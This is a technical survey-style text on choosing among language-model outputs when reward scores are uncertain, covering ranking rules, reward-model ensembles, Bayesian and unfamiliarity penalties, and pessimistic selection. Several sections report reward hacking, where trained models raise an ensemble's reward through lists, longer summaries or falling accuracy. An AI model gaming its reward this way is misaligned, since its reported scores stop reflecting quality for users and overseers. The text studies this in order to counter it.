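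Another loss counts mistakes about which units belong in a top group. The rule that minimizes it ranks units by their probability of belonging to the group, which is the probability of being best if the group has one member. For the top 20 of the 200 units, this rule missed about 10.1 true members on average, and expected rank missed 10.5. But the top-group rule's squared error in position was 29% higher than expected rank's. Expected rank was therefore a good general-purpose choice, although even the best rule for identifying the top group missed about half of it.

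The definition of the top group can matter more. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) simulate units with noise that varies from unit to unit, where 85% have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5. Ranking by the probability of belonging to the top 5% found 69% of the best units, while ranking by the probability of a value above zero found only 39%. The second method favoured units that were almost certainly a little above zero over units that might well be at 5. An evaluator that ranks answers by their chance of being acceptable can miss excellent answers in the same way.

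### Three rules with three winners

The mean, the expected rank and the probability of being best can each pick a different candidate. Suppose the evaluator considers three cases possible, and the qualities of answers X, Y and Z in each case are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case with 40% probability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Case with 35% probability | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Case with 25% probability | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
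| Chance of being best | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Expected rank | 2.20 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| Mean quality | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.44 |

X is the most likely to be best, but it comes last whenever it isn't best. Y never comes last and has the best expected rank. Z has the highest mean because it is excellent in one case. Y's mean is less than half of Z's, but Y beats each of the other two more than half the time. This is possible because the posteriors are not normal, so the output that usually wins a pairwise comparison need not have the higher mean.

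If Z's quality in the second case were 0.6 instead of 3, every rank would stay the same, and so would the choices based on ranks. But Z's mean would fall to 0.60, just below Y's, so the rule that maximizes the mean would switch to Y. Lin and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage of rank-based rules, and it is one when nobody can say how much better an excellent answer is than a good one. If the difference between 0.6 and 3 matters to the user, though, rank-based rules discard useful information.

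### The size of a loss

As with win rates, ignoring the size of quality differences can be dangerous. Suppose one answer is certain to have quality 1.0, and another has a 60% chance of quality 1.2 and a 40% chance of quality −5. Ranking by probability of being best picks the second answer, although its mean quality is −1.28, and would still pick it if the −5 were −5,000. Expected rank picks it too, because with only two candidates it depends only on which is more likely to be better. Choosing the answer with the highest posterior mean minimizes average regret, which does account for the size of a mistake.

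A high probability of being best can also reflect a trivial advantage. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* describes a comparison of clot-dissolving drugs in which one had a 52% chance of being the most effective and the next two had 22% and 18%. The three drugs had such similar estimated effects that the differences were unlikely to matter to patients.

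*Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* (Ades, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for ranking methods under uncertainty. If two options are equally uncertain, the one with the higher mean should rank first, and if they have the same mean, the less uncertain one should. Probability of being best and expected rank both fail this test. The posterior mean also fails, because it ranks options with equal means equally even when one is more uncertain. The test therefore assumes risk aversion, and it gives someone who wants the highest average no reason to prefer the less uncertain option.

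Ades and colleagues compared shortlists of equal length in ten analyses behind British treatment guidelines. Expected rank gave the same shortlist as the mean in all ten, and probability of being best did so in six. Their own rule takes an option's expected advantage over a reference and subtracts the expected loss from cases where the reference turns out better. The rule therefore counts every shortfall below the reference twice, so it accounts for the size of a loss without a penalty weight to tune. However, the choice of reference can change the ranking, as a penalty weight would. C scores higher than B (1.72 to 1.60) when the reference has a known quality of 0, but B scores higher than C (0.55 to 0.52) when the reference has a known quality of 1.

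### Cycles

A ranking by pairwise majorities may not exist. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described independent quantities X, Y and Z such that X probably exceeds Y, Y probably exceeds Z, and Z probably exceeds X. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, trace this paradox to a short note of 1959. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give an example with three-sided dice, which can stand for three answers whose possible qualities are equally likely:

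- first answer: 1, 5 or 9
- second answer: 2, 6 or 7
- third answer: 3, 4 or 8

The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each with probability 5/9. All three have a mean of 5 and an expected rank of 2, so neither criterion separates them. The first is most likely to be the highest, with probability 11/27 against 8/27 for each of the others. Replacing its 9 with 90 would raise its mean to 32 but leave all these probabilities unchanged.

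In a cycle of three independent quantities, each can beat the next with a probability as high as (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. With more quantities in the cycle, this limit rises toward 75%. Three correlated quantities can also exceed 62%. If three equally plausible reward models rank the answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century, with reward models as the voters.

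Cycles may be rare in practice. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand's figures imply that three pairwise probabilities, picked at random from all the combinations that independent quantities can produce, form a cycle in either direction about 3.6% of the time. Real posteriors are not a random sample of such combinations, so this is only a rough guide. Normal posteriors never produce a cycle, even with correlated errors, because the output with the higher mean is always more likely to be the better of a pair. Expected rank always gives an order, possibly with ties, because it adds up the pairwise probabilities instead of counting majorities.

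### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write almost the same answer twice, and this can change the choice under both rank-based rules. Suppose the three candidates are joined by a near-copy of C that is almost equal in quality and as likely to be slightly better as slightly worse. The two split C's 54% chance of being best, so each has 27%, and B now has the highest chance at 41%.

Expected rank changes in the opposite direction. The expected number of wins against the copy is 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. This raises C's total to 1.752 and B's to 1.740, so C moves ahead. Adding an answer that offers the user nothing new has therefore reversed both choices. C's posterior mean has not changed, and Ades and colleagues consider it important that an option's value not depend on the values of the others.

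A calculation that assumes independent errors hides the vote-splitting. It would count the copy as a second chance at an excellent answer, giving C and its copy about 38% each, against 22% for B. Merging near-duplicates before computing the probabilities avoids both problems. For the probability of being best, it is also enough to count an answer as best if its quality is within a small margin of the highest.

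### Drawing a winner at random

Thompson sampling uses the probability of being best without calculating it. It draws one possible quality from each candidate's posterior and picks the candidate with the highest draw. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) explains that this selects each candidate with exactly its probability of being best. From A, B and C, it would choose A 5% of the time, B 41% and C 54%.

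For a single final answer, this random choice is worse than always choosing C. The average quality falls from 1.80 to 1.68. The chance of picking the truly best answer also falls, from 54% to 46%, because the draw contains no information about which answer that is.

The method suits repeated choices in which each result informs the next. As evidence accumulates, the draws concentrate on the best option, so less is lost by trying worse ones. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) notes that Thompson sampling is very good at keeping the total loss over many trials low, but is not the best way to find a single winner.

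Thompson sampling becomes slow at finding the best option because it rarely tests alternatives to a strong leader. Once one option has a 95% chance of being best, the others together get only about one trial in twenty. A variant described in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) repeatedly draws a plausible score for every option until two different options have come out on top, then flips a possibly biased coin to decide which of the two to test.

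### Reward models that output distributions

All these rules require a distribution for each answer, and most reward models output a single number. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model with two outputs, the mean m and the logarithm of the standard deviation s of a normal distribution. It learns from ordinary preference pairs. The predicted probability that a person prefers y to y′ is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

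P(y preferred to y′) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean m − m′ and variance s² + s′².

Training widens the spread where the mean often disagrees with the labels, because a wider spread raises the probability of the recorded choice when the model ranks a pair wrongly. When the model ranks the pair correctly, a wider spread usually lowers that probability, so training narrows the spread. When Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels, the reported uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat data.

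The formula gives the chance that a person will prefer an answer, which is closer to 50% than the chance that the answer is truly better. Using it can therefore change which answer has the most expected wins. If the qualities of A, B and C are on the Bradley–Terry scale and a random annotator judges each pair, B has about 1.10 expected wins and C has about 1.18, so C ranks first. If the truly better answer always won, B would have more expected wins than C.

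Sun and colleagues don't rank answers by any of these probabilities. They use the model for training, where they subtract λu from the mean score. The uncertainty u is the average overlap between an answer's distribution and those of other answers, including answers to other prompts. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√(2ss′ / (s² + s′²)) · exp(−(m − m′)² / (4(s² + s′²))).

Overlap is a questionable measure of doubt for best-of-N. Two distributions with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1. If one of the standard deviations rises to 3, the overlap falls to 0.77, so the less certain answer gets the smaller penalty. The overlap also falls as the means move apart. With both standard deviations at 1 and means 4 apart, it is 0.14, so the penalty is small for answers with unusually high scores, which are the ones best-of-N selects.

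The training results were nevertheless good. On RewardBench, the model's mean scores picked the preferred answer 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for the average of five. Sun and colleagues then used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model and compared its answers with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps with the standard reward model, at 47.0% to 50.3% after 896 steps with the five-model ensembles, and at 54.7% after 960 steps with the new model and λ = 10. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and its preferences may partly explain why such a small model won so often. Results were worse when u was replaced with the standard deviation, or when each reward was drawn at random from its distribution.

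## Experiments that compare ways of combining several reward models

The main experiments with ensembles of reward models test whether best-of-N should use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Averaging usually produced most of the improvement over a single reward model. Penalties for disagreement helped in some settings and slightly hurt results in others. No way of combining the scores can correct a mistake that all the reward models share.

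### Five small models and up to 12,500 answers

Coste and colleagues made the first comparison of ways to combine reward models in 2023. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and an ensemble of five reward models chose among them. The five started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same preference pairs, differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the true quality of an answer, labelled the training pairs and graded the chosen answers.

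The three rules were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules beat the average result of the single models. The gain in the final grade reached about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Overoptimization appeared only with the mean rule and flipped labels.

These percentages depend on where the grader's scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. With flipped labels and N = 12,500, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice this often:

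| Parameters per reward model | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

The minimum won 58.3% of the time at 44 million parameters. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the three rules are about tied at that size. Yet this is the setting in which the mean overoptimized. This could happen if the mean occasionally picked a very bad answer, which lowers the average grade a lot but loses only one comparison.

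The same study's reinforcement learning runs suggest how averaging the reward models' scores can fail. With flipped labels, the variance between the five scores rose about 2.5-fold as training raised their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Optimizing the mean therefore led toward answers that some reward models rated much higher than others.

Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. A penalty weight of 0.5 worked best, but most reasonable values gave similar results. Choosing a single reward model by its loss on held-out pairs would not have been a safe substitute for an ensemble, because the 44-million-parameter model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

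### Separately pretrained models and human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on preferences from people instead of from a larger reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each one, using different random seeds. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model to ensembles built from several. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, with up to 64 candidates, and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, with up to 32.

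A larger T5 reward model judged how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model. At the largest N, the win rates were:

| Task and parameters per reward model | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | Minimum, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
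| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Conversations, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Conversations, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Conversations, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

With separate pretraining, the mean did best in every row except the first, where the penalty raised the win rate by one percentage point. On summaries, separate pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. With the largest models, separate pretraining raised the mean's win rate by 2.7 points, while subtracting the standard deviation lowered it by 0.5.

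The T5 grader was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore asked PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on this data, to judge the results from the largest reward models. It also rated results from single models significantly worse than those from ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining for the summary task, but showed no significant difference between kinds of ensemble for the conversation task.

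Five reward models take five times as much computing power to run as one of the same size, and a single larger model can be a better use of that power. Five models of 220 million parameters have 1.1 billion in total, but using their mean gave a win rate of 72.1% on summaries, compared with 79.2% for a single model of 770 million. Five models of 770 million did about as well on summaries as one of 3 billion, and slightly better on conversations (79.2% against 77.9%).

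### Why the cautious rules can lose to the mean

Statistical noise is enough to explain why the mean came out ahead. Suppose that five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 on every answer. Their lowest score is then 1.16 below the true quality on average, but this shift is the same for every answer and doesn't affect the order. What matters is how much each combined score varies at random:

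| Rule | Standard deviation of the combined score's error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.54 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | about 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.67 |

The rules ranked in nearly the same order with the largest separately pretrained ensembles. The median won 88.9% of the time on summaries and 79.8% on conversations, less often than the mean but more often than the minimum on both tasks. The cautious rules add noise, and they can make up for this only if the reward models disagree more about answers with inflated scores than about other answers.

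### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ most obviously in the number of candidates. Suppose that for one answer in 1,000, one of the five reward models gives a score 10 points too high, while the other four agree on the correct score. The error raises the mean by 2, leaves the minimum unchanged and adds 16 to the variance, so the mean minus 0.5 times the variance falls by 6. With 64 candidates, such an answer appears for only about 6% of prompts, but with 12,500 it appears for almost every prompt. A weakness of the mean could therefore be nearly invisible in the experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues and obvious in that of Coste and colleagues.

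Errors in human labels may also differ from those in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, who flipped labels at random. Random flips don't teach a reward model any consistent false preference. Each member of the ensemble probably fits them somewhat differently depending on its seed, so disagreement is a useful warning. But if human annotators consistently favour, say, longer answers, every member learns the same bias and disagreement won't reveal it.

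*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a replication that varies label quality more widely, with about 5% to 45% of the labels wrong. The replication uses ten very small reward models that take a language model's internal representation of an answer as input. Training one on 10,000 examples takes less than half a minute on an ordinary processor, which made it practical to cover 240 combinations of task, language model, reward model, label quality and amount of data. But the replication combines the ten scores only by averaging, so it cannot show whether a penalty becomes more useful as the labels get worse.

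The penalties also differed in form and strength. Coste and colleagues subtracted 0.5 times the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation, which is a larger penalty whenever the standard deviation is below 2. At a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the penalties are 0.125 and 0.5. If the scores in the two studies have similar scales, Eisenstein and colleagues penalized ordinary disagreement much more heavily. They also used a fixed weight of 1, while Coste and colleagues reported the weight that had worked best.

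The size of the reward models may also matter. Both studies found the clearest benefit from a penalty with their smallest models, which had 7 million parameters in one study and 220 million in the other. Neither study varied the number of candidates, the kind of labels and the form of the penalty separately, so their results cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Errors that every member shares

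If all five reward models overrate an answer by 2 points, the mean, median and minimum of its scores rise by 2 and the standard deviation stays the same. The mean minus any multiple of the standard deviation therefore also rises by 2, so every rule in these experiments ranks the answer as if it were 2 points better.

One of Coste and colleagues' published examples may show such an error. The prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty each selected an answer that named the right airport, but the answers gave distances of 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles respectively. At most one of these can be right. All five reward models may have given higher scores to answers with precise distances without being able to check them.

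Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. A rule that uses only the scores would therefore make the same choice in both cases, so it cannot be right in both when the best answer differs.

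They also calculate how much averaging helps when errors overlap. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

error variance of the mean = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected variance between members = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The second formula assumes that any constant offset for a prompt is the same for all members. For five models with σ² = 1, the results are:

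| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two variances always add up to σ², so for a given size of individual error, the members agree most when their average is least reliable. Adding members doesn't help much either. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reward models would only lower the error variance of the mean from 0.60 to 0.50.

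For best-of-N, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average loss from not choosing the best candidate is at most 2√(2v · log N), where v is the variance of the error in the mean score, or a somewhat larger number if the errors are not normal. Going from 64 candidates to 12,500 raises this limit by only about half. The proof assumes error tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that make large N most dangerous.

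Measuring a shared error requires an outside standard of quality, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the standard looks exactly like an error common to all the reward models, because it affects every comparison with the standard in the same way. They propose using two standards with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge model. A standard that makes the same mistakes as the reward models instead hides the shared error, which could have happened with the T5 grader.

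Data from Eisenstein and colleagues give a rough idea of how much error comes from each stage of training. On summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave its own best-of-64 choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, and models with separate pretraining gave them 2.35. About 0.25 of the inflation came from the fine-tuning seed and another 0.28 from pretraining. An ensemble with shared pretraining can correct only the error from the fine-tuning seed. Biases in the preference data affect all the models, so they don't show up in these differences.

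Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about training a language model on the mean of n reward models. They treat the reward models as independent draws from all those a training procedure could produce. As n grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of all those possible reward models, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals true quality, but if the average is biased, adding reward models only brings the result closer to that of training on the biased average.

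Their theorem concerns training that penalizes a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, rather than best-of-N, but the two are related. In their experiments, best-of-N with up to 10,000 candidates came close to the highest reward that any method could achieve at the same distance from the original model. They didn't test ensembles.

The clearest examples of shared errors come from reinforcement learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble to train the conversation model, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models in the ensembles all gave these changes higher scores, so differences between their scores did not reveal the errors.

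Even reward models from different companies can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model using the average judgment of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further from its ordinary answers than best-of-N does, so the same judges might have worked well for choosing among 64 candidates.

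### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model. The researchers froze its pretrained weights, trained a small set of added weights and applied a Bayesian approximation to the added weights. The resulting model gives each answer a score and a variance Λ. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The experiment again treated the scores from a larger reward model, this one with 7 billion parameters, as the true reward.

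With an ordinary reward model, true quality started to fall at large N. Subtracting a penalty of either k√Λ or kΛ from the score, where Λ is the variance and k is the penalty weight, gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better at smaller N. The mean of an ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary reward model, and adding a Bayesian penalty to the ensemble improved the results further. Yang and colleagues plot results for a range of k, using the same reward model to grade the outputs and to label the training data. The results therefore don't show how well a weight chosen in advance would work on human judgments.

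For an ensemble of n Bayesian reward models, the adjusted score with the standard-deviation penalty is

mean of the scores − (k/n) · √(Λ₁ + … + Λₙ).

This penalty depends on the uncertainty in each reward model's own score, not on how far apart the scores are. If every model has the same variance, an answer with scores of 0 and 4 gets the same result as one with two scores of 2. The experiment therefore tests a different kind of uncertainty from the disagreement between models that Coste and colleagues penalized. The formula also assumes that the models' errors are independent. For five models with equal variance, it makes the standard deviation of the mean only 45% of a single model's, which is too small if their errors are positively correlated.

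### Better uncertainty estimates and better choices

*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates, not the answers they would select. Each method gives every answer an interval, which is its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. For pairs of answers with a known preference, *RewardUQ* checks whether the preferred answer has the higher score and whether the two intervals overlap. A method does well if the intervals are separate for many correctly ordered pairs and few wrongly ordered ones.

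If a reward model gets 80% of pairs right, for example, its grade is

(share of pairs confidently right)/0.84 − (share of pairs confidently wrong)/0.36.

With 47% of pairs confidently right and 3% confidently wrong, the grade is 0.48. Each percentage point of confident mistakes lowers the grade by more than twice as much as a percentage point of confident successes raises it. The grade improved less and less as the reward models got larger, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

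A method could earn that grade of 0.48 by giving every answer the same uncertainty. Two answers' intervals would then be separate whenever their scores were far enough apart, and scores that are far apart are usually in the right order. But such a method would never change which answer best-of-N picks, because it would subtract the same amount from every candidate's score.

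## Experiments that penalize unfamiliar outputs or limit the selection

*From Curiosity to Caution* computes its uncertainty penalty with a single reward model, using a second, smaller network to measure how unfamiliar each answer is. In its tests, the penalty prevented much of the harm from choosing among many answers, and on two of three tasks, selecting by the penalty alone worked best. Other methods leave the scores unchanged and limit how strongly selection can favour the highest-scoring answers.

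### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" methods reward an agent for reaching situations that a prediction network handles badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses this and counts prediction error against an answer:

1. Run typical answers through the reward model and record the features that one of its internal layers computes.
2. Train a small network to predict these features. The language model writes the training answers itself, so this step needs no quality labels.
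3. For each new candidate, compute α, the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest r − λα, where r is the reward model's score.

Computing α costs about as much as computing the score.

The paper uses λ in two ways. In its formula, λ = 1 gives the score and the error equal weight, since the researchers standardize both. In the experiments that vary λ, λ = 1 means using the error alone, which fits the formula (1 − λ)r − λα, where r is the score and α is the error. The paper gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results match those for 0.8 in the experiments that vary λ. The error therefore probably counted about four times as much as the score (0.8/0.2).

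### The linear theorem

The paper proves that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Each answer to a prompt is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its true quality is a weighted sum that depends only on directions in a small subspace V. The reward model weights those directions correctly but also gives weight to directions outside V. The predictor trains only on answers inside V, so its error on a new answer is roughly proportional to the answer's distance from V.

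If λ is large enough to offset the reward model's irrelevant weights and the predictor has enough outputs, the expected loss from not choosing the best candidate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. For plain best-of-N, the expected loss is

(1 − s/√(s² + t²)) · s · M,

where s is the standard deviation of true quality, t is the standard deviation of the reward model's error, and M is the average highest value among N standard normal draws. M grows roughly like √(2 log N), so the penalty eventually wins.

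Overoptimization doesn't occur in this setting. With s = t, plain best-of-N achieves 71% of the best candidate's quality at every N, so its expected quality keeps rising as N grows. The errors are normal and independent of quality, and Gui and colleagues proved that in this case a higher score never means lower expected quality.

"Eventually" can also mean a very large number of candidates. Let s = t = 1 and suppose the predictor measures distance from V perfectly. With one irrelevant direction, the limit on the penalized rule's loss is 0.80, and the loss of plain best-of-N exceeds it from about 190 candidates. With 100 irrelevant directions, of which the reward model uses only one, the limit is about 10, and the loss of plain best-of-N exceeds it only beyond 10^250 candidates. At N = 512, the penalty would slightly lower quality in the second case, because most of the distance from V comes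 from harmless directions.

The theorem also makes a strong assumption about training data, which is that the predictor trains only on answers the reward model scores without error, while the candidates also vary in other directions. In the experiments, the same language model writes both the training answers and the candidates, so nothing ensures that unfamiliar features are the ones the reward model gets wrong.

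### Tests with up to 512 candidates

The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write answers and OASST, a small reward model from 2023, to score them. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The percentages of correct choices were:

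| Task and N | Reward model alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, best N | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The paper's headline 15.5% improvement on GSM8K is a relative gain that compares the combined score at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. The combined score's lead is 9.6 percentage points when both use N = 512 and 3.3 when each uses its best N. The penalty didn't remove the decline entirely, since accuracy with the combined score fell 1.5 points between its best N and N = 512.

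Varying the weight on GSM8K gave these accuracies at N = 512:

| λ in the experiment | Equivalent subtracted weight | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | score not used | 79.8 | 72.9 |

In the last column, the predictor learned to imitate a randomly initialized network, as in one well-known curiosity method. The predictor's error was a much weaker signal there, so the benefit depends on features the reward model has learned.

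Lightweight predictors led to higher accuracy at N = 512 than full-size ones, despite their higher training error. The full-size predictors had a training error of 0.127 and led to accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, while the lightweight ones had errors of 0.242 to 0.281 and led to accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. According to the paper, a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

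### Why the penalty alone can win

One reason is that the reward model was poor on the harder tasks. On BigBench-Hard, the answer it scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, so giving its score any weight was likely to make the selection worse. Using the penalty alone means choosing the most familiar answer. This works if typical answers are fairly good, but it can't find an answer that is excellent because it is unusual.

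The penalty may also reward familiar formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to follow a special marker. According to the paper, most answers to the easier problems contained the right number, but some broke the format, and the penalty filtered those out. On one problem, the reward model ranked a wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a correct answer with the marker from 976th to first.

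A program that checks for the marker could provide part of this benefit with almost no computation. The researchers didn't compare their method with best-of-N restricted to properly formatted answers, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning. For conversations with no required format, the gain could be much smaller.

### Soft selection

Lowering each score separately can also prevent a selection rule from finding a good answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which each of two answers gets the lowest possible reward from some reward function that fits the data. A rule that uses the lowest reward for each answer therefore scores both answers the same.

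Soft best-of-N instead keeps the scores and draws candidate i with probability proportional to exp(βrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. A β of 0 gives a random pick, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. With β = 2 and the posterior means as scores, it picks A 11% of the time, B 36% and C 53%. These probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, but a ranking alone isn't enough to compute them.

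This rule ignores the standard deviations, so C remains the most likely choice no matter how uncertain its score is. Like Thompson sampling, it also lowers the expected quality of a single answer, here from 1.80 to 1.64. Randomizing makes sense only as a hedge for someone who suspects the top scores are wrong but doesn't know which lower-ranked candidate to prefer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a tighter limit on the loss from soft selection when there is overoptimization. In its experiment, soft selection helped when the reward model was weak.

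### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how much more likely selection can make any answer. Their algorithm draws N answers and finds a threshold t at which the average of

w = max(0, r − t)/β

over those answers equals 1. It then goes through a set of sampled answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to w, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further random answer.

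Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and the top two answers have weights of 1 and 3, so the best-scoring one has a 75% chance of being selected. With β = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.6 and only the top answer remains. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold by the same amount, but the gaps between scores still affect the weights. The acceptance step also needs an upper limit on the scores.

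The weight w is the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, the average error on the selected answers is at most

√(average of w²) · ε.

Let w be the number of times more likely an answer becomes after selection. For best-of-N, the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The square root of that average is about 16 at N = 512 and keeps growing with N. For Huang and colleagues' method, w never exceeds 1 + R/β, where scores run from 0 to R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely, however large N is.

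The guarantee limits how much worse the method can do than another way of producing answers. C measures how rare the other method's answers are for the language model. If the goal is a random correct answer and the model solves the problem 10% of the time, C is 10. With a suitable β and a large enough N, the loss is at most a constant times √C · ε, and no method that only samples and scores answers can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can lose an amount of order ε^(2/3) even at its best N. Ignoring constants, when C is near 1 and ε is 0.001, these formulas give 0.001 for the new method and 0.01 for best-of-N. But ε has to be in units of true quality, and choosing β well requires knowing both ε and C.

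Huang and colleagues tested the method with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 candidates. Each cell gives the percentage lift in accuracy over a single answer, first for inference-time pessimism and then for best-of-N:

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
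| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The test also favoured pessimism, because it used the best β for pessimism but a fixed N for best-of-N. The paper's theory predicts small differences when answers are either right or wrong, because best-of-N is then nearly optimal at a well-chosen N.

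### HedgeTune and fitted weights

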